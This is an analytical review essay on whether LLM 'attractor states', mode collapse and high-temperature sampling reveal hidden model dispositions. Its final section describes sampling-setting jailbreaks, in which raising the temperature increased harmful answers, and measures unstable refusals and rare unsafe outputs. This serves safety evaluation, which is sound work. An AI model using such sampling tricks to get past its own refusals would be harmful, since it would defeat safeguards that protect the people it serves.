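To see whose habits prevailed when different models debated each other, Ko and Geiping scored each model's ending on a scale where 0 is its usual ending with a copy of itself and 1 is its partner's usual ending. Claude Haiku moved least, to 0.27 on average. It also pulled all five of its partners further than they pulled it, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was too small to be reliable. GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest, to 0.67, but it had only one partner, GPT-4o mini.

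This measure can make a model with variable endings look more easily led than it is, because random variation in its endings with its copy also counts as movement towards the partner. That makes Claude Haiku's low figure more striking, since its endings varied more than those of three of its five partners. Across all 17 pairings, the gap between the two models' endings shrank by 23.6% on average, so most of the difference between partners remained.

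In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku stopped to ask whether the two sides had tested their agreement or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite called this a "critical metacognitive insight" and began analysing the conversation too. When a language model scored all the messages for traits such as flattery and commenting on the conversation, Claude Haiku's partners showed the largest rise in such comments. Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 mostly made their partners more flattering.

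A habit that a model shows with different partners is better evidence about that model than one it shows only with a copy of itself. By that standard, the evidence that commentary is a habit of Claude Haiku is stronger than the evidence for any habit GPT-4.1 nano shows when talking to itself.

### Signature and disposition

All of this establishes a *signature*, a feature of the output that helps an observer tell which model wrote it. A model can have a signature without having a strong tendency. Suppose a text is drawn from Kwon and Zou's collection, with each of the four families equally likely to have written it. If the text is about religion, the families' rates imply a 50% chance that it came from DeepSeek, up from 25% before anyone read it. Yet fewer than one in twenty of DeepSeek's texts were about religion, so anyone who expected its next text to be religious would nearly always be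 wrong.

Models' signatures also appear in their ordinary answers. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), a classifier learned to tell models apart by these answers, and shuffling the words barely reduced its accuracy. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found such traces even in models trained on another model's output and in lightly retrained versions of the same model. Altering the wording weakened the traces but did not remove them. It would be surprising if models that differ this much in normal use became identical when they broke down. Supporting the fourth view requires evidence that a breakdown tells us something about a model that its ordinary answers don't.

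A model's particular habits may come from its training data. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen writes so many exam questions because it trained on a lot of them. One of DeepSeek's repeated passages was a mathematics problem and its solution in a file format for storing chats, with the answer labelled as coming from "gpt". DeepSeek may have been reproducing a training example or writing a new one in the same format. Reproduction would fit what Barbero and colleagues found when they gave open models an empty user turn and got back text that closely resembled the models' post-training examples.

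A model's dispositions come from its training data, so a signature of this kind can be evidence about them even if it also comes only from that data. But a recited exam question is mainly evidence that the question was in the data, and we would need separate evidence to know what the model does when a student asks for help with an exam.

The subjects a model writes about most often don't show what it is good at. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest rate of the four families, but Kwon and Zou note that it isn't necessarily worse on legal tests. They give this as an example and did not compare preference with skill across subjects. The two could plausibly differ because a legal question supplies the topic that the bare openings left out.

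### Stability across seeds and wordings

A signature should count as a disposition only if it recurs when the random seed and the exact wording change. The topic preferences meet this standard fairly well. When Kwon and Zou split their openings at random into two halves with the same mix of styles, each family's topics were nearly the same in both. But openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more medicine and biology, while conversational ones led to more mathematics and programming. A claim about what Qwen tends to write about therefore has to specify the style of opening.

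Agents also behave consistently when they have no task. According to *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025), agents told to do what they wanted built projects, investigated how they themselves work, or philosophised, and each model tended to favour the same activity across runs.

The most persistent habit is GPT-5.2's drift towards designing systems and procedures, reported in an Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. In the tests, copies of several models talked for 30 turns, starting from five differently worded invitations to discuss anything. In a further test that banned frameworks, protocols, version numbers and decision trees, copies of GPT-5.2 began by discussing why busy days can feel alike, but by turn 22 they had built a branching scheme for choosing a ten-minute task. With the same ban and climbing as the set topic, GPT-5.2 stuck to climbing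 in all three runs but analysed a slip off the wall as a chain of technical failures. The tests are small, but a habit that reappears after an explicit ban is unlikely to be caused only by the wording of the prompt.

Not every model has such a habit. The same author found no clear signature in the open model OLMo, whose conversations covered varied topics and sometimes ended in looping goodbyes. The starting material can also create a pattern that looks like the model's own. *Mapping LLM Attractor States* (Bricknell, 2026) found a "sensual / embodied" cluster among DeepSeek V3's end states, but about a fifth of the conversations it was given were already close to pornographic. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such cluster in the same test, so the model mattered as well as the input.

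Different models may also share a stable pattern. In tests by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and models from Google, DeepSeek and Qwen all settled into the meditative exchanges known as "spiritual bliss", while Claude Haiku 4.5, also from Anthropic, mostly did not. Such an ending can be a real disposition of each of the four models even if it does little to distinguish them.

### Prediction of ordinary behaviour

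A model's profile can be stable under one condition and still be a poor guide to what the model does under another, as research on personality questionnaires shows. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), 25 models answered 300 questions about habits such as flattery and needless refusal, 30 times each. Their answers were consistent, but the average correlation with human ratings of how the models behaved was only 0.09. The human ratings correlated at 0.51 with ratings by other language models, so they were not simply noise. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) report similar gaps, the latter even when the test scenarios closely matched the questions.

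The topic preferences show direct signs of this problem. When Kwon and Zou put the same openings inside a chat template, the format that users see, the models often asked what the user wanted to discuss. In another test, they asked 14 models for a metaphor about time. The answers varied without the template, including mirrors, architects and currencies, but with it most of the models wrote that time was a river or a weaver.

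Lopez-Sola and colleagues connected endings to later behaviour by giving models dangerous requests after the conversations had finished. Safe responses rose more after conversations that reached the blissful state than after those that didn't. But the conversations that reached it came mainly from Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the others from GPT-4.1 nano and Grok, so differences between the models, rather than the endings, may explain the result. The whole conversation was also still in the context when the models received the dangerous requests. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) explains why this matters for questionnaires, where a model's answers may match its later behaviour because both reflect something stable in the model, or merely because the answers are still in the context and influence what it does next.

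GPT-5.2's tendency toward procedures would be a good habit to test in fresh conversations. If it is a general disposition, GPT-5.2 should answer an ordinary request for advice with a framework more often than models whose conversations with themselves end differently. The comparison would need many unrelated models. Kwon and Zou's 16 models come from only four families, which can be ranked in just 24 ways, so even a perfect match between the families' rankings in breakdown and in ordinary use would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

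## Does the training of the assistant create the recurring patterns?

GPT-5.2's procedures and Claude Opus 5's mapmakers must come from some stage of training. If a pattern is already present in the base model, its appearance in a breakdown fits the view that something older lies under the assistant. But if post-training creates the pattern, it belongs to the assistant, and the breakdown has exposed nothing underneath. The best-studied pattern is *mode collapse*, the narrowing of a model's output to a few typical answers. For example, a chatbot that gets the same open question many times tends to give nearly the same answer each time.

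### Early evidence of mode collapse

Janus's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) compared davinci, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with text-davinci-002, a version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When Janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept generating replies that there is no one answer, even at temperature 1, and often gave its next token a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied much more. When Janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

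Janus doubted that this was just the equivalent of a lower temperature. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the ranking of the options, but text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers seemed mostly unrelated to the base model's. Janus also rewrote part of the answer about bugs and let the model continue at temperature 0, and it usually produced almost the same ending, once word for word. Janus called such endings attractors and found none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures.

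The post originally blamed *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Janus later added a correction after learning that text-davinci-002 had not been trained this way. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate highly rated answers. That post found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in models trained with RLHF, some of which were less predictable than base models. So Janus's observations pointed to post-training, but not to a particular method.

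### Sameness within and between models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same narrowing in more than 70 models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real chats, sampled 50 answers to each request from every model, and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about wealth and success.

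Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that two answers to the same request will always look similar because they share a subject and a format. When they measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, the pairs typically had similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The lower end of the range between models is therefore about what different ideas would produce. But the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither study compared the models with people, who may also repeat one another.

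Both teams found one dominant answer when they asked for a metaphor about time, the best-known request. In Schaeffer's tests of 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers compared time to a river. But answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, so this result overstates how little the models' answers vary in general.

Neither study tested whether the sameness comes from post-training. Kwon and Zou's results offer a hint, because the river and the weaver dominated when the models had a chat template, but the metaphors varied without one. The models were the same in both conditions, so their training had made the river the usual answer in the chat format without erasing the other metaphors.

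### How ratings could narrow a model's answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the preferences of the people who rate answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters have this *typicality bias*, they will rate a conventional joke above an equally good unusual one, and a model trained on their ratings will become more conventional.

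Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair equally correct and had also scored each for overall helpfulness. The answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability tended to score higher. The estimated strength of the bias, $\alpha$ (0 would mean no bias), was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

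A short derivation shows what this does to the model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability of giving answer $y$ to some request, and let $u(y)$ be the answer's real quality. The reward is then

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y).$$

RLHF usually looks for new probabilities $\pi(y)$ that give a high average reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

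where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away. At the maximum, $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y))$ must have the same value for every answer, because otherwise shifting a little probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Solving for $\pi(y)$ and putting in the reward gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{u(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

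If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. This leaves the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$, which is above 1 whenever raters favour typical text.

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 3, the weights become $0.5^3 = 0.125$, $0.3^3 = 0.027$ and $0.2^3 = 0.008$, which rescale to probabilities of 78%, 17% and 5%. If $\gamma$ were 10, the first joke would appear over 99% of the time. Sampling at temperature $T$ raises probabilities to the power $1/T$, so a $\gamma$ of 3 has the same effect on the three jokes as sampling from the base model at a temperature of one third.

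The measured $\alpha$ shows that the bias exists but doesn't determine how large $\gamma$ is in a real chatbot. Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and $\beta$ depends on the developer. The formula also describes the ideal end point of training, which a real model may not reach.

Collapse doesn't require biased raters either. GX-Chen (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argues that this kind of objective narrows a model's output by construction, whatever algorithm is used to optimize it. The reason may be the factor $\exp(u(y)/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a reward only 0.3 higher than a rival's multiplies an answer's odds against that rival by about 20. The factor can also change the order of the answers, which raising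 their probabilities to a power cannot do. A typicality bias alone would have made 42 more dominant, so something else must have put 97 ahead of it.

### Why a higher temperature does not undo it

If the collapse amounts to a lower temperature, raising the temperature should reverse it. This would work for a one-token answer but not necessarily for a longer one, because the formula applies to whole answers and the software picks one token at a time.

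Imagine a base model that begins half its stories with "Once" and always continues with the same story. It begins the other half with "Last" and then chooses evenly among ten stories. All 11 stories are equally good. Suppose training cubes each story's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the "Once" story has a weight of $0.5^3 = 0.125$, and the ten others have a combined weight of $10 \times 0.05^3 = 0.00125$. The "Once" story therefore ends up with 99% of the probability, because this training favours the opening with fewer continuations. Even at a temperature of 3, the trained model still begins with "Once" 82% of the time.

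Janus's results look much like this. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers about bugs hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon turned into nonsense, but until then they were still heading for the usual conclusion.

The gaps in scores can be too large for a higher temperature to offset, even when the answer is a simple choice. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts that called for an equal spread over several options. The models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls, and on some prompts the gap exceeded 14. At temperature 2, a gap of 14 still makes the favourite about 1,100 times as likely as its rival.

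### Which stage removes the variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares a base model directly with the models trained from it. This was possible because the developers of OLMo 3 publish its intermediate versions. The researchers gave 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model prompts from 15 tasks, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

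Two of the three lines of models were trained in three stages. In *supervised training*, the model imitates example answers. In *preference training*, it sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. In the last stage, *reinforcement learning*, it is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much variety changed at each stage, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%.

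| Line | Supervised training | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

This is by far the best evidence that post-training causes the narrowing, since every line started from the same base model. It also weakens the claim that typicality bias is the main cause, because Think lost 62 points before it was trained on any preference data. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the training examples caused the loss, because Think learned from about 2.3 million solutions written by only two other models. Instruct, which started from the supervised version of Think and was then trained on examples from more sources, regained part of the lost variety. Typicality bias could still have contributed indirectly, since the two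 models that wrote the solutions had also been post-trained.

Other models lose variety at other stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised training preserved variety and preference training removed it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some models instead vary too much, more than the data they should match.

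Some of this loss of variety is harmless, because a model that makes fewer mistakes also gives fewer kinds of answer. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Stories became much more alike, but a language model acting as judge preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all its variety in stories and won only about half of its comparisons.

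Language models often write stories about a lighthouse and a character called Elias. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Claude's mapmakers may have a similar origin, but outsiders can't check because Anthropic does not publish its training data.

### Getting the variety back

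Zhang and colleagues found that changing the request recovers much of the variety that post-training removes. Their method, *verbalized sampling*, asks for several answers and the probability of each. Even when a model gives the most typical reply to a request for a range of jokes, that reply contains varied jokes, not just the most typical one. In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as an ordinary request and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. When asked to name US states this way, Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large body of web text, whereas an ordinary request mostly produced California and Texas.

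Verbalized sampling may work just as well without the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for many answers and found no advantage. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage after the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For Llama 8B, the scores were 92.4% and 93.8%. Schaeffer's team also raised variety through prompting.

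Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning without retraining. Their test was narrower than this conclusion. When they stopped Think from writing out its reasoning before it answered, variety did not recover, and accuracy on harder problems fell sharply. This shows that the reasoning format did not cause the loss, but it leaves open what asking for several answers would have done.

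The suppressed answers are still in the model, and a user can get many of them by asking politely, without causing a breakdown. They also don't look like a hidden second personality. In Schaeffer's tests, the alternatives to comparing time to a river included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a train and a glacier, and they came largely from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Besides the most common answer, there seems to be a wide range of less likely ones. The assistant is disposed both to compare time to a river when asked for one metaphor and to offer a range when asked for several, and neither disposition is truer than the other.

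### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

Variety between answers is easy to compare across training stages, but long conversations between copies are harder to compare. The most famous pattern in these conversations comes from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described it in May 2025 in the model's *system card*, the safety report published with a release, and named it the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Two copies with no task would begin by discussing consciousness, move on to effusive gratitude, and end with spiritual phrases, emoji and silence. One exchange in *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* closes with folded hands, "Namaste" and a stage direction for perfect stillness. According to that post, roughly 100% of open-ended conversations end this way. The card also reports the pattern within 50 turns in about 13% of tests where the model had a specific task or role.

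The pattern surprised the people who found it. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, Anthropic's researchers recall seeing similar transcripts online before the pattern appeared in their own unrelated experiments. They say its importance is still unclear.

Scott Alexander offers an explanation in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the character that best fits this description is "kind of a hippie". Hippies talk about consciousness slightly more than other people do. When Claude replies to Claude, this bias accumulates with each message.

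A toy calculation shows how small a bias can produce this pattern. Suppose each message has a 5% chance of turning an ordinary conversation spiritual, and a 0.5% chance of turning a spiritual one back. Then 5% of conversations would be spiritual after one message, and 88% after 60. If a human user changed the subject often enough to raise the chance of turning back to 20%, only 20% of conversations would be spiritual after 60 messages. If instead a new version of the model lowered the chance of turning spiritual from 5% to 1%, the 88% would fall to 40%. The ending of a long conversation between copies can therefore make a weak tendency look overwhelming, and a minor change in training can make that ending much less common.

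Alexander attributes the patterns to post-training, but the evidence is mixed. In the tests by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, models from Google, DeepSeek and Qwen reached similar endings, so Claude's character can't be the whole explanation. Those companies also train their models to be warm and agreeable, which might be enough to produce these endings. Pre-training is the other obvious candidate. Two AI systems with no task may well begin by discussing what they are, and people writing about the nature of consciousness often turn to meditation and religion, so a base model in that conversation might do the same.

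Some people suspect instead that Claude seeks out the state because it enjoys it. Much of the language in the transcripts is joyful, but this does not establish their claim, because a model can describe a state as joyful without steering towards it. To show steering, researchers would have to interrupt the conversation with another topic and find that the copies returned to bliss more often than their general leanings would predict.

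### How the endings changed between Claude versions

If bliss were a fixed feature of language models, it should persist across versions. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports 200 conversations for each of several Claude models. In each conversation, two copies of the model talked for 30 turns after being told, in various wordings, that they could act freely.

| Model | Most common topic | Typical ending |
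|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | "Spiritual bliss" (32% of conversations) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The performative side of the exchange (46%) | Single emoji back and forth (57%) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular talk about being unable to stop (55%) |

Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of Opus 4.6's and Mythos Preview's. Emoji per conversation ranged from 1,306 for Opus 4.1 to 0.2 for Opus 4.5.

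The card states that the bliss ending disappears entirely from the 4.5 generation onward, but Lopez-Sola and colleagues saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 settle into meditative exchanges. The results probably differ because the teams counted different things. Anthropic's description of bliss mentions affirmations in capitals, infinity symbols and celebratory emoji, which a quiet exchange about stillness lacks. The starting instructions also differed. It is safer to conclude only that the exuberant form disappeared.

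Such a large change within about a year makes it unlikely that these endings come straight from human writing in general, because most of that writing must have been available to every version. But the change doesn't show that post-training is the cause. Anthropic may have changed the pre-training data, the examples, the rewards or all of them between versions, and the card includes no comparison between any of these models and its base version. Anthropic is also unsure whether the differences amount to personalities or only to "trained stylistic tendencies".

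One of these endings resembles the model's behaviour in ordinary use. According to the card, Mythos Preview tends to wind down conversations with people earlier than they expect, even on topics it seems engaged in. Copies with the same tendency would each try to have the last word, which is roughly what happened. This is among the better examples of a pattern between copies that matches everyday behaviour, although Anthropic doesn't report how often the model ends conversations with people early.

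In another, less formal comparison, a user sent nothing but "hi" over and over. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became curt and eventually said it was not responding. Opus 3 treated the messages as a meditative ritual, Opus 4 listed facts about each number, and Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies. Mythos Preview often invented long serial stories. Anthropic ran this test at scale only on Mythos Preview, so the descriptions of the other models may reflect single conversations.

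Two later cards have no section on conversations between copies: Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. The September card does score "spiritual behavior", such as unprompted prayers and mantras, in over 4,000 automated investigations of each model, and reports no meaningful difference between models. But in those investigations another model was questioning Claude and could keep changing the subject, so a low score doesn't rule out bliss in conversations between copies.

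### OLMo at successive stages of training

The most direct evidence on where these endings come from is in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*. The paper compares finished models such as GPT-5.2, and it also runs the same test on OLMo 3 at several points in post-training to check a version of the reversion claim, in which copies fall back into "base model mode" and repeat themselves.

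After supervised training, the conversations collapsed almost at once. At an early point, the copies recited what an assistant is for, then added more and more postscripts offering further help. By training step 6,000, all five conversations had become exact loops in which each copy repeated a polite offer to help. The conversations varied much more after preference training, and included a programming tutorial and a fantasy story that kept advancing. Early in reinforcement learning, the copies discussed physics, gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five conversations ended in what the author calls "zen", with a leaf emoji and short lines about being present and waiting. Only two of the five ended this way in the released model.

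The loops after supervised training are evidence against reversion, because they consisted of the stock assistant phrases the model had just been trained to produce. An offer of help is a natural reply to a user, but when the "user" is a copy that also offers help, neither has anything to respond to. The loops look like a habit learned from conversations with people and applied where it makes no sense.

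Preference training had the opposite effect on variety in Karouzos's tests, lowering it by 23 points for Instruct. But Karouzos and colleagues compared separate answers to one prompt, while the post followed a conversation to see whether it progressed. A model could open every conversation in nearly the same way and still develop it well. Instruct's preference data also included conversations of several turns, which might have taught it to move a discussion forward.

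The sample is very small, with only five conversations for each version of OLMo, one per opening prompt. If half of a model's conversations ended in loops, all five would do so only about 3% of the time, so the result at step 6,000 is probably real. The "zen" result is weaker, because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. The fall to two out of five in the released model could easily be chance.

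There are doubts about some of the finished models too. A reader noticed that the copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from the first message as if both were AI systems, and asked whether those copies had received different instructions from the other models. The author also had one copy play a human user. Grok's conversation began with an office worker's spreadsheet and ended with messages in capitals and emoji about fantasy football and a video game boss. So, at least for Grok, the pattern does not depend on both copies speaking as assistants.

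### What matched runs would add

There is fairly good evidence that post-training narrows the range of single answers. Post-trained models give a narrower range than the base model they came from, and in one case researchers have found the stories behind the habit. The evidence that post-training also shapes conversations between copies of a model is much thinner. The endings change between versions of Claude and between stages of OLMo's post-training, but neither comparison includes a base model, so we can't tell whether post-training created the bliss ending or made a rare ending common.

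OLMo 3 would allow the missing comparison. A base model will hold a conversation if the text labels the speakers, so researchers could give the base model and every later version the same openings and let each talk to a copy of itself. Five conversations would not be enough. If the base model reached bliss 1% of the time, five conversations would have only a 5% chance of showing it at least once, while 200 would have an 87% chance. A rate of 1% in the base model and 30% after reinforcement learning would mean that training had amplified a pattern the base model already had.

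A second test could separate the model's own leanings from the tendency of any text predictor to continue in the style it is given. Researchers could take conversations between two copies of the finished model, cut them off halfway to the blissful ending, and have the base model write the rest. If the base model reached that ending as often as the finished model does, post-training would matter mainly for how the conversation starts. If it usually moved to other subjects, the finished model would have learned its tendency towards bliss during post-training.

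## Does high-temperature sampling uncover tendencies or add noise?

If post-training narrows a model's answers somewhat as a lower temperature would, raising the temperature might bring back answers that training made less likely. A higher temperature keeps the ranking of possible next tokens the same, so it may magnify tendencies that are hard to see in ordinary use. But it also makes irrelevant tokens more likely, and one bad token can derail the rest of the answer, so most of what appears may be noise.

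### How the two effects combine

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a dangerous request with either a refusal or an unwanted opening such as "Sure". If the unwanted opening has probability $p$ at $T = 1$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}.$$

An opening with a 1% chance at $T = 1$ has about a 0.01% chance at $T = 0.5$, 4.5% at $T = 1.5$ and 9% at $T = 2$. In 300 replies, a tester would expect to see it about 27 times at $T = 2$ and probably not at all at $T = 0.5$.

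Raising the temperature moves every choice towards an even split, not specifically towards bad conduct, so a model that complies 99% of the time would refuse more often.

Now add 100,000 senseless tokens, each scoring 15 below the refusal, as in the earlier example of a sentence with one sensible next word.

| Temperature | Refusal | Unwanted opening | Senseless token | Unwanted share of sensible openings |
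|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% | 0.01% | almost 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 96% | 0.97% | 2.9% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 0.84% | 81% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.18% | 98% | 9% |

As the temperature rises from 1 to 2, the unwanted opening becomes rarer among all replies but more common among those whose openings make sense. The model therefore appears to become safer by the first measure and less safe by the second.

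Raising the temperature is also guaranteed to preserve the order of options only for single tokens. For example, a model might begin with "I" 60% of the time and go on to refuse in 90% of those cases, but otherwise begin with "Sure" and always comply. At $T = 1$, it would refuse 54% of the time and comply 40% of the time. At $T = 2$, it would refuse 41% of the time and comply 45% of the time, because refusal depends on two uncertain steps and compliance on only one. A high temperature can therefore change which whole answer is most common, even without any senseless tokens.

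### Telling a magnified tendency from noise

Scoring coherent answers separately from gibberish, as suggested in the table, helps, but it can introduce its own bias if refusals are short and harmful answers are long. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing the text, a 20-token refusal stays intact 82% of the time and a 200-token harmful answer only 13% of the time. Discarding the damaged texts would then remove a much larger share of the harmful answers than of the refusals.

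A second check is to sample the same prompts at several temperatures. If higher temperatures magnify an existing tendency, the behavior should become more common mainly on prompts where it already had some chance of appearing at $T = 1$, whereas noise should also damage answers to harmless prompts.

The most direct check is to measure how often the rare answer appears at $T = 1$, where the software uses the model's probabilities unaltered. An answer with a 1% chance per sample has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300 samples. An answer with a 1 in 10,000 chance would need about 30,000 samples to reach the same 95%, which takes a lot of compute over many prompts.

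Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more readily, then weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it. If $q$ is the altered model's probability for an answer, $p$ is the original's, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ samples is

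$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

If the altered model writes a certain harmful answer 20% of the time and the original writes it 0.02% of the time, each appearance in the altered model's samples counts as a thousandth of an answer. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Other methods are meant for still rarer outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$.

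High-temperature sampling could in principle serve as the altered version, since the software can calculate an answer's probability at both temperatures. But most of the samples would be wasted because they would be gibberish with almost no weight.

### What happens to refusals

Concern that temperature affects safety goes back to 2023, when Huang, Gupta and colleagues published *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. According to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), changing sampling settings such as temperature was enough in that study to raise the rate of harmful answers substantially.

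Reasoning models seemed to have the same weakness. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 answer each harmful request five times. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests with five safe answers fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

That measure partly reflects how much the answers vary. At temperature 0 the five answers are nearly the same, so checking all five amounts to checking one. If a model answered safely 90% of the time on every request and its answers varied independently, all five would be safe for only 59% of requests. In the same study, the 8-billion-parameter model gave safe answers 46.6% of the time with greedy decoding and 47.7% of the time at temperature 0.6, yet all five of its sampled answers were safe for only 18.3% of requests. The average answer does not seem to have become less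 safe, though the comparison is rough because the greedy figure comes from a larger set of requests.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured consistency more directly. Four open chat models responded to 876 harmful requests at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five random seeds at each, and another language model sorted the replies into refusals, partial answers and full answers. The five replies fell into different categories for an average of 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. But full answers were rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%.

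So the models became less consistent without complying more. Larsen suggests that the replies at temperature 1 may have been too incoherent to help anyone. But chat models usually write coherently at that temperature, and the study did not score coherence separately, so the reason is uncertain.

Part of the inconsistency came from outside the models' probabilities. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests, probably because of tiny hardware rounding differences. The judge was also inconsistent, giving mixed labels to identical replies for 9 of those 154 requests.

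The rest occurred mostly where the right response was least clear. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of 112 requests involving copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed. None of 15 requests about self-harm were unstable. This looks more like the lack of a settled response to particular requests than random damage to the text.

Howard and colleagues ran the fullest test of high temperatures. They gave seven open chat models 2,650 prompts, about half of which called for a refusal. They recorded each model's greedy reply, then drew ten samples at each of three temperatures. A panel of three models judged the replies, and a separate program flagged degenerate text. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals remained coherent refusals. The table shows the share of refused prompts, for five of the models, where at least one of the ten samples was coherent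 and did not refuse.

| Model | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |

This is good evidence that high temperature magnifies existing tendencies, because the samples were coherent and the rates rose steadily from a level already visible at temperature 1. It is much weaker evidence of hidden malice. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so answering them was not a failure. And when a model's greedy reply was a harmless answer, only 0.7% to 1.4% of its samples at temperature 2 were harmful. If high temperature had released a malicious character, more of those samples should have been harmful.

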